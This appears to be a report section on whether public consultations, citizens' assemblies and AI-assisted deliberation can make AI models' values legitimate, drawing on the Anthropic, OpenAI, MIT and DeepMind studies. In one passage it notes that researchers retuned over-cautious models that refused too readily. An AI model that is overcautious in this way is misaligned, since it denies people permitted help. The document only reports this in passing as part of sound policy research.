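### Who decides what goes into the Model Spec?

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and that staff from a range of departments approve the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the text. The company says it has also made many changes because of public input from feedback forms, published criticism and exercises like the 2025 survey.

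Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes, along with problems that staff discover, changes in the company's policies, and new products or abilities. A member of the public can therefore start a change but can't approve or block one.

Developers can also revise the text after the public has commented on it. The 2025 survey based its prompts on the February 2025 version of the Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. However we interpret the 80% agreement, it does not automatically apply to the new version.

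### Surveys and deliberation

Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants in the Anthropic exercise and the OpenAI survey did not have discussions with one another. Anthropic's participants could read one another's statements but not reply to them. Huang and colleagues call the exercise an "online deliberation process" in their announcement, but their later paper lists discussion between participants among possible improvements for future exercises. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings only to researchers.

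Discussion might have changed the results as well as the experience. Agreeing that a chatbot should be fair is much easier than agreeing on what it should say about a disputed election. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may support the same principle but disagree about how to apply it, and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour to illustrate what an abstract rule would mean in practice. OpenAI's survey used concrete examples but gave people no general rule to consider. Members of an assembly could discuss both, and revise a rule after seeing an answer it led to.

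Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used a method closer to a mini-public. It holds community forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs. Participants answer a survey, read background material, discuss the subject in small online groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A 2023 forum on generative AI brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US to discuss how chatbots should behave.

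Ratings from people who have taken part in a forum like this would be roughly comparable to those from assembly members, with the same problems of self-selection and politeness. Someone who has ranked answers alone can say whether the task was clear, but has seen almost nothing of how the company will use the results. Participants in AI surveys may therefore not be as enthusiastic as members of the Scottish or French assemblies.

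### Who judged the exercises?

The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises collected many judgements, but mostly of rules and answers.

| Exercise | People asked | Their task | Who made the final choice | What they could say about the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Vote on rules and propose them | Researchers at Anthropic and CIP | A form for questions and feedback |
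| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | Invited members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Discuss how good character develops | Anthropic's staff | No ratings reported |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank answers and give reasons | OpenAI's internal reviewers | No ratings reported |
| CoVal's follow-up test | 685 earlier participants and 297 new people | Rank new answers | No rule change was at stake | They ranked answers, not the process |

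Huang and colleagues say that nobody used their feedback form to report a bad experience. This is weak evidence of satisfaction, because most people who are mildly annoyed by an online survey just close it. CIP called the exercise a success, citing the public model's lower bias and equal performance on other tests rather than anything participants had said about the process.

On the typical statement, one side's share of the vote exceeded the other's by about 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues argue that such broad agreement makes it less likely that some groups will reject the rules because they feel unrepresented. This may be true of the rules themselves, but the experiments on mini-publics suggest that people also care who took part and whether the authority followed the advice. Agreement among participants can't show how outsiders would react to either. To test the prediction,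 researchers would need to tell people who hadn't taken part how the rules were made, then ask whether they accepted them.

The raters who compared Anthropic's models had played no part in writing either constitution. If the researchers had told a random half of them which model followed the public's rules, they could have measured whether knowing this made people more willing to accept that model's answers. OpenAI could similarly have shown the 685 people who returned for its follow-up test which proposals it had adopted and declined, and asked whether they thought the decision was fair.

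## What do experiments with AI-assisted decision processes show?

Other researchers have run experiments on processes in which AI does some of the work, such as interviewing people, arguing on their behalf or removing their posts. None of these processes set the values of a real model, but they come closer to doing so than citizens' assemblies do. One of the experiments also addresses a question that research on assemblies leaves open.

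### Contributing, and seeing what others contributed

Members of an assembly give their own views and hear everyone else's. Outsiders usually do neither, so comparing the two groups can't show whether giving views or hearing others' matters more. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) examined the two separately in *AI and Collective Decisions*. The team, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited 181 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

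About half of the participants first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives, their work and three policies: a $30-an-hour federal minimum wage, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones. In a later session, they voted on all three policies, as did newly recruited people who had not been interviewed.

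After voting, roughly half of each group explored a display of the interviewees' views. A language model used each interview to predict how strongly that person would support the proposal, and the display showed each interviewee as a small figure positioned by that prediction. Users had to open the profiles of a likely opponent, a likely supporter and someone in between. They could read summaries and hear these people describe their experiences in their own voices. Everyone else went straight from voting to the result.

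The result always went against the person's own view, as in the Irish experiment on a basic income. The table shows, in standard deviations, how three of the groups differed from the fourth, which had neither the interview nor the display. A gain of 0.7 would lift an average person above about three quarters of the comparison group.

| Measure | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
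| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Understanding how the decisions came about | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

(The last column adds up the separate effects and the interaction between them, which Fulay and colleagues report individually.)

The display clearly increased trust and understanding. Its effects on feeling heard and on willingness to abide by the decisions were smaller and not quite significant (p = 0.06 for both). Willingness to abide is the measure closest to losers' consent. For one statement in that measure, about still adhering to decisions one disagrees with, the display raised ratings by 0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

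The interview alone made people feel heard, and it raised agreement with the most direct statement, "I felt heard during this process", by two points on a seven-point scale. But it had no significant effect on trust, understanding or willingness to abide by the result. This seems to count against the theory that people accept decisions more readily when they have had a voice, since participants had 45 minutes to answer questions about their lives. But the sample was small enough to hide a moderate effect on trust. Voice may also matter only when people can see that someone received what they said. One interviewee who never saw the display told the researchers that when a proposal passed, "they must have listened", but that if it failed, they wouldn't feel heard.

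The two treatments also interacted. The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who had given no interview, but by only 0.18 among those who had (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so took losing harder. If that's right, showing people what others contributed raises trust most among those who contributed least, which would help anyone trying to win over outsiders.

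There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The interaction was only moderately significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many the researchers tested. The interview groups also consisted of people who had finished a long interview and returned for a second session, while the other groups were new recruits, so anyone who hated the interview could have dropped out. The comparisons between people who did and didn't see the display avoid this problem, but the effects of the interview, and the interaction, may partly reflect who came back.

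### The people who had neither

The researchers later spoke to three of the people who had only voted and seen the result. One called the experience "so impersonal" and wondered whether the other participants existed. Another had not felt heard: "I was like, okay, this is some bull". A third wanted to know how the researchers had programmed the AI.

These people were the closest the experiment came to including outsiders, but they had more say than a typical chatbot user because they had voted. They had also received almost no explanation except that the majority disagreed with them. Part of the display's benefit may therefore come from giving people any explanation at all.

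The display combined the spread of opinion, personal stories, real voices, written summaries and questions that asked users to take another person's point of view. We can't tell from the experiment which of these worked. In Finland and California, by contrast, descriptions of a panel did little to increase trust. Hearing a nurse talk about staff shortages may do more to persuade people that a process is serious than reading a sentence about random selection.

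People who had seen the display said they had learned more and thought their opponents were more rational, but their support for the three proposals did not measurably change. They were also no more eager to talk to the people they had listened to.

### Trust in a result that the researchers made up

Fulay and colleagues invented the results so that every participant lost. To match, they showed each person profiles of real interviewees and their actual stories, but chose a selection tilted towards the other side. Someone who favoured the $30 minimum wage saw profiles whose predicted support for it averaged 41%, while an opponent saw profiles averaging 63%.

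This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but it means the display increased trust in votes that had no effect on the outcome. One interviewee who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". Another, who had seen it, wondered at first whether the percentages were real, but was reassured by finding their own recording among the profiles.

The MIT experiment shows that a persuasive display can raise trust in a result the organisers chose beforehand, though it doesn't show how often flawed processes get high ratings. A developer could do the same with real quotations, by choosing whose interviews to feature. Researchers could test whether people can tell the difference by showing half of them an honest selection and the other half a slanted one. If both halves trusted the process equally, the display would be useless as evidence that the process was sound,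 and outsiders would need an independent check of how the organisers had chosen the interviews.

### Sending an AI agent instead

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues let AI argue on people's behalf. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and giving people ownership of their data.

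Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10.

| Process | What the person did | What the AI did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued their own case in a group chat | Four agents played invented people, and another drafted the budget | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Answered an agent's questions beforehand | The agent argued for them against agents speaking for invented people | 6.9 |
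| A single AI | Answered the drafting AI's questions | It wrote the budget alone, using this interview and four invented ones | 6.1 |

People preferred direct discussion to being represented by an agent, but they didn't rate it as significantly fairer. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in procedural fairness ratings ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so any real difference is probably small. People rated both as fairer than the single AI, direct discussion by 0.30 standard deviations and representation by an agent by 0.25.

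Anthis and colleagues say that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, but the share depends on the measure. Their figure matches a questionnaire that people filled in after each process (0.26 ÷ 0.38). The share would be a little under 60% on the 1-to-10 comparison in the table, and about 40% on the ratings people gave during the processes.

Some participants found their AI representative too polite. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Others struggled to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion. No participant talked to another person, so the study can't show how representation by an agent compares with an ordinary assembly. When asked to imagine that comparison, participants split about evenly.

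Participants also can't easily notice one kind of unfairness the researchers found. In thousands of discussions between agents representing simulated people, an agent pulled the final budget closer to its client's wishes if its instructions told it to write more or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or ran on certain models also had more influence.

In a version that used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the budget about 6.2 percentage points closer to a simulated client's wishes. Each ten extra words per message added about 0.36 points, so an agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent at all. Someone with a terse agent might call the process fair without knowing about this disadvantage. Still, 80% of people were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate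 such a system to gain undue influence.

### A simulated gap between insiders and outsiders

Anthis and colleagues also ran 1,000 discussions in which agents wrote rules for how AI agents should behave when many work together. This task is much closer to value-setting than dividing a budget is. Simulated people then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the rules represented their views. They gave an average of 4.65 to the rules from their own group's discussion and 3.97 to rules from a discussion in which they had no representative. The rule they most wanted appeared in 90% of their own group's documents and in 69% of the others.

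Language models produced all of these ratings, so the ratings are not evidence about people and do not supply the missing measurement for AI. The models also rated the content of the rules, not whether anyone had the right to write them. The result is still a useful reminder that a participant may prefer a process simply because it gave them more of what they asked for. This reason should be weaker in a developer's survey of a thousand people, where each person would affect the rules far less than each of the five agents did in these discussions.

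### People who only hear that AI is involved

Everyone in the Anthis study had agreed to take part and then tried the processes. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) instead surveyed people who only read about such processes. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 German adults short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising arguments or flagging disruptive behaviour. Each person read six descriptions, with the task randomly attributed to AI in three and to human moderators in the other three.

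When a human did the job, 47% were willing to take part and 57% expected a good discussion, compared with 40% and 48% when AI did it. The measure of expectations combined answers to five statements, including ones about the fairness of the process and people's trust in it. The differences are modest, about 0.3 points on seven-point scales, but they come from changing a few words.

Of the 761 people who explained why they had turned down at least one AI-run discussion, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. The penalty varied by task. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use, but rated AI fact-checkers much like human ones.

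This fits an older German experiment by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, people thought AI decisions were less legitimate than human ones overall, but more legitimate when AI supported officials than when it replaced them.

People who have used AI in a discussion can be much more positive. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, participants often preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by a human mediator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that studies like this one require or pay people to take part, so they miss everyone who would have stayed away on hearing that AI was involved. The results are compatible if AI mediation is better than people expect, or if the people who would dislike it most never try it.

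That problem is worse for consultations about AI itself. In the German survey, the penalty was largest among people who saw AI as risky and shrank or disappeared among those who saw benefits in it. In the Anthis study, people who already used AI and liked it were more satisfied with all three processes. If a developer used AI to run a consultation on how its chatbot should behave, the developer could lose some of the people whose objections it most needed to hear. Matching the sample by age, sex and education wouldn't fix this, because views about AI don't depend only on those traits.

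### Juries of Facebook users

Content moderation on social media is a closer parallel to a company consulting its users. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) examines decisions about whether Facebook should take down a post. One way to decide is to use a digital jury, a group of users who consider the post together. The researchers expected users to prefer juries to the alternatives because juries are more democratic.

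Researchers surveyed 93 American Facebook users who had no part in the decisions. Each respondent saw four disputed posts and read that Facebook had removed each one or left it up. The researchers randomly varied whether a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had supposedly decided. Respondents then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether it should have the authority to make such decisions.

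The expert panel scored highest, 1.7 points above the jury and 1.8 above the algorithm on a combined scale with a range of 20 points. The jury scored 0.7 points lower than the paid contractors. That difference could be due to chance, but the data make a large advantage for the jury unlikely. In the Irish experiment, by contrast, a representative mini-public clearly improved on parliament deciding alone.

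Whether people agreed with the decision mattered far more than who made it. Moving from one end of the five-point agreement scale to the other made a difference of about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. The Swedish experiment on begging found the same pattern, but the participants here were users of a company's product.

People's comments help explain the low opinion of juries. About 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought nobody would vet them properly. One person complained that jurors "are randomly chosen and could be just about anybody", though assembly organisers advertise random selection as a strength.

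How much people trusted the jury also depended on how the researchers asked. When people compared all four processes directly, 28% picked the jury as the most trustworthy and 14% picked the contractors. So the finding that juries are no improvement on a company's own workers is less certain than the finding that people preferred experts.

Judging a post is also different from writing the rules. It resembles judging a court case, where people may reasonably want training and impartiality. Choosing a chatbot's values involves deciding whose priorities should count. Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft a platform's moderation guidelines, but their experiment did not test who should write rules. Someone who wants an expert to decide whether a post incites violence might still want the public to decide how much a chatbot should defer to its user.

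### Paid volunteers and short tasks

All of these people answered through online panels or websites for paid work. Such samples can match a population by age or politics and still lack people who avoid computers, refuse surveys or have no patience for an AI interviewer. The MIT team required participants to have good approval ratings from earlier work on Prolific and paid them $10 an hour. Pan and colleagues paid $1.82 for a 15-minute survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a similar site. People who regularly do such tasks may tolerate an impersonal process that others would abandon, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how the wider public would react.

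The tasks were also much shorter than an assembly. Participants had less effort to justify and less reason to please the organisers, so their ratings may be less inflated. But they had little chance to build the trust that could come from watching a process over months. Neither Fulay nor Anthis followed participants long enough to see whether their opinions lasted.

Very little was at stake in these experiments either. No employer would have to pay $30 an hour because of a vote on Prolific, and no company would spend the Anthis budgets. People might forgive an AI agent for misrepresenting them in an exercise, but not when the result will govern a tool they use at work. They might also judge a company's consultation more harshly than a university's, because the company profits from the product. None of the experiments varied who ran the process, and none let the organiser reject participants'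 requests, as developers sometimes do.

The largest gap in the evidence is that everyone in the MIT experiment voted, so even the people who saw only the display had taken part to some extent. A fairly cheap way to fill it would be to add a group with no vote and no interview, and show the display to a random half of it. That would test whether seeing other people's contributions can build trust among people who made none.

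## Can a collective process justify an AI model's values to people who took no part?

A developer that has consulted the public could defend its model's values with a short argument:

1. We consulted a varied group of people and treated them fairly.
2. The group endorsed these values.
3. So the people our model affects have reason to accept these values.

No developer has stated this argument so bluntly, but OpenAI named greater legitimacy as a goal of its survey. A consultation can help justify a model's values to outsiders only if some version of the argument works.

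A collective process doesn't by itself justify an AI model's values to people who took no part. Suppose the residents of a block of flats discuss noise, hear everybody out and vote for silence after nine. People in the block across the road may think this is a good rule, but the vote gives them no reason to turn their music down. They had no say, nobody at the meeting spoke for them, and they can't vote to change the rule.

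### What the argument leaves out

The phrase "treated them fairly" describes how the company behaved towards participants. Huang and colleagues gave participants an equal say, but nobody outside the US could join.

The claim that people "endorsed these values" also needs qualifying, because the researchers reworded the statements that people had voted for and made further choices in training. Someone who voted for a respectful AI has not endorsed every answer that a model picks as the respectful one.

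"Reason to accept" is the vaguest part. Participants in that exercise asked for an impartial chatbot, and the resulting model was more reluctant to give political opinions. Imagine a user who would prefer frank opinions. The vote might give this user a reason to accept an impartial chatbot in several ways:

- **As evidence.** If people who disagree about much else all want impartiality, the user may have underestimated the case for it. But the participants answered alone and heard no experts, so this is fairly weak evidence.
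- **As a fair compromise.** The model has to behave in some way by default, and a default that very different people support is less arbitrary than one that a few employees prefer. The user can disagree with the rule and still put up with it.
- **As an authority, like a law.** It is hard to see how the vote could have this kind of force, since nobody gave a thousand strangers the right to decide for this user.

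The developer's best option is to defend the process as a fair compromise, which only requires it to be better than the likely alternative of staff deciding alone. But this defense assumes that everyone needs the same rule. A company could instead let each user choose how frank a chatbot is about politics. It can't leave the choice to users when the model's answers may harm other people, as with the tailored political messages that OpenAI declined to allow. These rules most need a shared decision, and some of the people with the most at stake may never use the chatbot.

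Another difficulty is that Huang and colleagues selected statements that both groups of participants supported. This makes the result easier to accept, but partly because few people would have objected anyway. Almost everyone would accept without a vote that a chatbot should be honest, for example. Outsiders most need a justification where people disagree, such as on whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first. The method tends to drop statements on these questions, even though the model still has to act when the two values conflict.

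To reach the conclusion, a developer would have to add at least five claims:

1. The participants could reasonably stand in for the people the model affects.
2. They understood what the rules would mean in practice.
3. The company adopted what they endorsed, or gave good reasons for departing from it.
4. The model behaves accordingly.
5. The rules don't seriously wrong anyone, and people who object have some way to get them changed.

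An outsider who is 80% sure of each of the five claims, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The claims probably aren't independent, because a company that recruits participants honestly is also more likely to report honestly on what it adopted, so the outsider's confidence in all five should be somewhat higher.

Even all five might not be enough. Lafont would deny that outsiders should defer to a group whose reasons they haven't considered, however well the group did its work. But her argument concerns laws, which people have to obey. A developer who asks users only to put up with a default has less to justify.

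### How a company's position differs from a government's

Companies and governments both choose the question and decide which answers to adopt, so the Belgian finding that overriding a mini-public can backfire probably applies to AI companies too. The reaction could be worse if people suspect a commercial motive.

But a minister who turns down an assembly's proposal can say that voters put the government in office and can remove it. A company's chief executive can't say this, because they answer to a board and investors.

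It is harder to say whether the benefits of consulting people carry over to AI. The Irish gains came from people who distrusted politicians, and a group recruited by a distrusted company may not have the same appeal. In the small Facebook study, users rated a jury no better than paid contractors, which also gives little reason for optimism.

The organisers of a national assembly also know which population its members should resemble, whereas a developer could try to match its users, everyone its model affects or the whole world. This choice can decide the result. About a third of the people in OpenAI's survey lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's population. If 80% of Americans and 40% of everyone else supported a rule, it would win 53% support in a sample that was one-third American, but only 42% in one that mirrored the world.

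In the Irish study, a mini-public lost about half of its advantage when it had slightly too many graduates, which suggests that outsiders may care about such imbalances. But we can't apply this finding to a global chatbot until someone decides what a balanced group would be. It probably applies best when a developer consults people in one country about how a model should behave there.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether public input changed a model's behaviour. Anyone can question a chatbot, which makes it easier to test than most government policies, but users can't see how it would have answered without the public's rules. Only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's help, can train both versions and compare them, as Huang and colleagues did. The gains from following advice will probably carry over only if outsiders believe the company's claim that it followed the advice.

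No election or referendum follows an AI consultation. In Ireland, a referendum did more than a mini-public to get the losing side to accept a decision. Unless they or a government hold a vote, developers can't expect that benefit, and they can't use the common defence that mini-publics only advise and the voters decide.

However, users can often switch to another chatbot, while people outside a national assembly can't easily switch governments. Research on mini-publics can't show how the ability to leave affects outsiders' judgements, because the people studied didn't have that ability. Someone who can leave may judge a consultation less harshly, or not bother to judge it at all.

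Finally, developers can revise their rules often. People who dislike a rule can hope to change the next version, much as the losers of an election can hope to win the next one. But frequent revisions make public endorsement go out of date faster. Anthropic added its disability principle to a list that it replaced less than two years later. Most experiments on mini-publics ask people to judge a single decision, so we don't know whether their findings apply to rules that may change within months.

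### Abiri's public constitution

If a company can't supply the missing steps, a government might. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a constitution written by a company lacks legitimacy for two reasons. One is opacity, because a published constitution lets people judge the general principles behind a model but not trace why it gave a particular answer.

Another problem is that Anthropic doesn't belong to a political community. Abiri, a legal scholar, thinks democratic laws get much of their authority from citizens seeing themselves as the authors. Anthropic wrote its constitution for humanity in general, but humanity doesn't govern itself as a group. Abiri compares Anthropic to Facebook, which set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions on users' posts. The Board works rather like a court, but it applies rules that Facebook wrote.

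He proposes that each country write its own AI constitution in four stages:

1. The government and schools teach people about AI and about how a constitution shapes a model.
2. The public suggests ideas and raises concerns, through hearings or online.
3. Experts, policymakers and representatives of the main interest groups draft the text, largely in private.
4. The public debates the draft, and then a referendum or an elected body ratifies it.

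The law would require developers to train every sufficiently powerful model in the country on the resulting constitution. People who thought a model had violated it could complain to an AI court. If the court ruled, for example, that a lending system had unfairly turned down qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, developers would use the case as an example when training later models. Independent auditors would test how models behaved.

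This plan has nearly everything the developer's argument lacks: a definite population, a vote, an outside check on behaviour and a way to complain. But Abiri wants to shield the drafting from the public so that the drafters can compromise, while Ballangé would trust a mini-public only if outsiders could follow its discussions throughout. Publishing the reasons for each compromise might satisfy part of her demand.

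The plan works much less well across borders. A user in Kenya has no more reason to accept a model whose constitution Germans ratified than one whose constitution Anthropic's staff wrote. Abiri acknowledges that companies may be unwilling to tailor their models to each country and that poorer countries may be unable to make them do so. A US court might also rule that telling a company which principles to train on is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

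Ratifying an AI constitution doesn't make it fair to everyone. A majority could vote for rules that make a chatbot demean a religious minority. Many national constitutions protect rights that an ordinary majority can't remove, and a public AI constitution would need similar protection to give the minority any reason to accept it.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a more modest plan for the US. A council of 100 people, chosen to represent the country, would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. It would select three constitutions from a pool that includes some from leading AI companies, rather than draft its own.

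Choosing between finished documents is easier than writing one, and the council would have far longer to learn than most assemblies. But members could choose only from what others had written, so a good option might never reach them. Under the proposal, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, which would give companies influence over the people judging their work.

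### A global consultation, or an independent assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helped develop the case for citizens' assemblies, wants to include the whole world. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposes starting with the AI companies' own products because they already reach so many people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Chatbots would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months.

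Slower stages would follow. People from different countries would discuss the draft with one another online, and national and local assemblies would then send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly. Each stage could correct or replace the one before it. Landemore doesn't expect the result to be legally binding, but hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has.

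She concedes that the first draft would have "limited legitimacy", because the people who answered might not represent humanity. She also warns that AI models aren't neutral summarisers. *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. In some cases they were more secular or individualist than those of any society on earth.

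Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded people, most obviously women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect process, but it doesn't show that women had reason to accept those constitutions at the time. Likewise, people whom the first consultation missed could fairly withhold acceptance until a later stage included them.

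Landemore also says that Anthropic's 2023 exercise showed that public input can improve a model as well as confer legitimacy. The public model was less biased, but Huang and colleagues didn't test whether outsiders thought its rules were more legitimate.

A later proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The proposal concerns how fast companies should develop powerful AI, not what values a model should have.

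Landemore and Tang argue that companies and countries would rather slow down together than race, but only if each can trust the others to slow down too. That trust requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, but if a company hires them and sets the danger thresholds, its rivals have little reason to be reassured.

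A company that picks the participants, the questions and the auditor for an assembly on its AI model's values can't expect much trust from people who already distrust it. An outside body could run the assembly instead, and the company could promise to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why it won't. That would remove the company's control over the questions, but outsiders would still need its help to find out whether the recommendations had changed the model.

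A process can also be independent without seeming so. Many French people doubted that the Citizens' Convention for Climate represented them, although its members were broadly representative. A global assembly on AI would face the same suspicion in many countries.

Tang has particularly emphasized verification. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang told Japanese television that every check on AI must be open and that people must be able to verify what AI is doing. Tang also said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating.

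In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang for the website Lawfare in October. His introduction explains why assemblies might be useful. Popular demand for AI regulation has surged, but people have yet to settle what kind of regulation there should be and who should be in charge. Frazier points out that opinion polls can give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals, while members of an assembly have time to compare those proposals and see what each would cost.

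### The Citizens' Track

Other campaigners want to connect many smaller discussions to international decisions. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and three co-authors, describes a plan to give public deliberation a regular place in bodies such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They published it on 6 July 2026 to coincide with the Dialogue's opening, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Officials would create "docking points", where they would have to hear and consider what assemblies around the world had concluded.

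The plan covers the values of AI models as well as government policy. According to the plan, inclusive processes build "deep public legitimacy". That claim goes well beyond the evidence on outsiders, most of whom knew little or nothing about the British climate assemblies.

Local assemblies could reduce the problem by turning more outsiders into participants. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign has been developing a toolkit to help communities hold their own. But 10,000 assemblies of 50 people would include only half a million people, or about 0.006% of the world's population. Nearly everyone would still have to rely on other people's decisions, so the docking points and public replies from officials matter more to outsiders than the number of assemblies.

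Assemblies might also be better at some jobs than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. An assembly could similarly examine which public proposals an AI developer turned down and whether its reasons were good enough. Ordinary people can judge whether an explanation is evasive, even if they can't check how the company trained the model.

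### Do consultations provide cover for company decisions?

Some critics think that company consultations mainly make decisions look more democratic than they are. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing" and distinguish three kinds of participation. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives a clear summary of the three:

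| Kind of participation | What it involves | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Work | People supply something useful, such as data that trains a model, sometimes without pay or consent | The company |
| Consultation | People give their opinions, for example in a one-off focus group | The company |
| Justice | Communities have a lasting relationship with the developer, from which both sides benefit | The community and the developer together, including whether to build the model at all |

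By this standard, the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises were consultations. Participants also supplied training or test data through their votes and rankings. Neither company let them decide whether to build a model.

The criticism has a historical basis. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American companies widely adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 80s. They brought in future users to improve products and save time and money. The products improved, but the process was very unlikely to give the users any power.

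Meta may be a more recent example. The company held forums on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in 2023 and 2024. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) still cites reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that a few people often set the rules for AI behind closed doors. Siu is the lab's associate director, so she is unlikely to oppose such forums.

Companies may also shape the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes random selection and deliberation as the dominant approach in research on AI and democracy, and notes that AI labs now fund work in this field. A company has more reason to fund research on running better consultations than on whether it should be making the decision, although its funding doesn't make a finding wrong.

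To claim that an exercise is a cover, critics need evidence that the company would have done the same without it. In Anthropic's case, the disability principle is evidence against the claim, though it was only one principle. OpenAI's record fits the criticism better because the company held back on the larger changes that participants supported, though it gave its reasons. A company could answer the critics by publishing its planned rules before consulting anyone, so that outsiders could see what changed.

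The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects even to sincere consultations. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI doesn't meet a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral problems. He also thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt calls for it. He would rather democratize the government agencies that carry out collective decisions.

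His objection about resources fits the evidence on who takes part. Graduates were over-represented even among volunteers for the well-paid Austrian council. A developer that relies on whoever has the time to comment may give privileged people even more influence.

The claim that consultation duplicates existing institutions is less convincing for chatbots. Laws forbid some chatbot behavior, but they mostly leave open how frank a chatbot should be about politics or how it should balance helpfulness against caution, so somebody has to decide. Whether that decision needs democratic approval probably depends on the size of its effects, and a rule that influences what hundreds of millions of people read is more like a use of public power than a spam filter's settings are.

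### Elected governments, experts or users

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to decide how much risk the public should accept from AI. She wants any system of governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. She also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

Voters can remove a government, but not a company or a citizens' assembly. This is the best argument for leaving the most important rules to legislatures, especially rules that protect people who don't use AI. But a legislature represents only one country, and a government that could dictate a chatbot's political opinions might use that power against its critics. Elected governments therefore seem better placed to forbid serious harms than to write an AI model's whole constitution.

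Experts have a different advantage, which is public trust. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. The Facebook users who preferred expert panels to juries had a similar view. Rose, who used to work at Meta, suggests that the public should set values and priorities while experts put them into practice.

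Putting values into practice often means making further choices about values, which is a problem for Rose's division of labour. Huang and colleagues made such a choice when they adjusted their over-cautious models to be less cautious. The division would work better if experts had to report these choices and take the important ones back to the public.

Rose also says that Taiwan's democratic innovations raised trust in government from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. The innovations may have helped, but Taiwan also elected a new president in 2016 and handled the first year of the pandemic unusually well. We can't tell from the two figures how much of the rise came from consulting people.

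A third view is that users should decide by choosing between products. If people who dislike a model's values can easily leave, the developer may not need a collective process to justify those values to them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that people inside today's AI systems have "no exit and no voice", and calls for systems that people can leave with their data.

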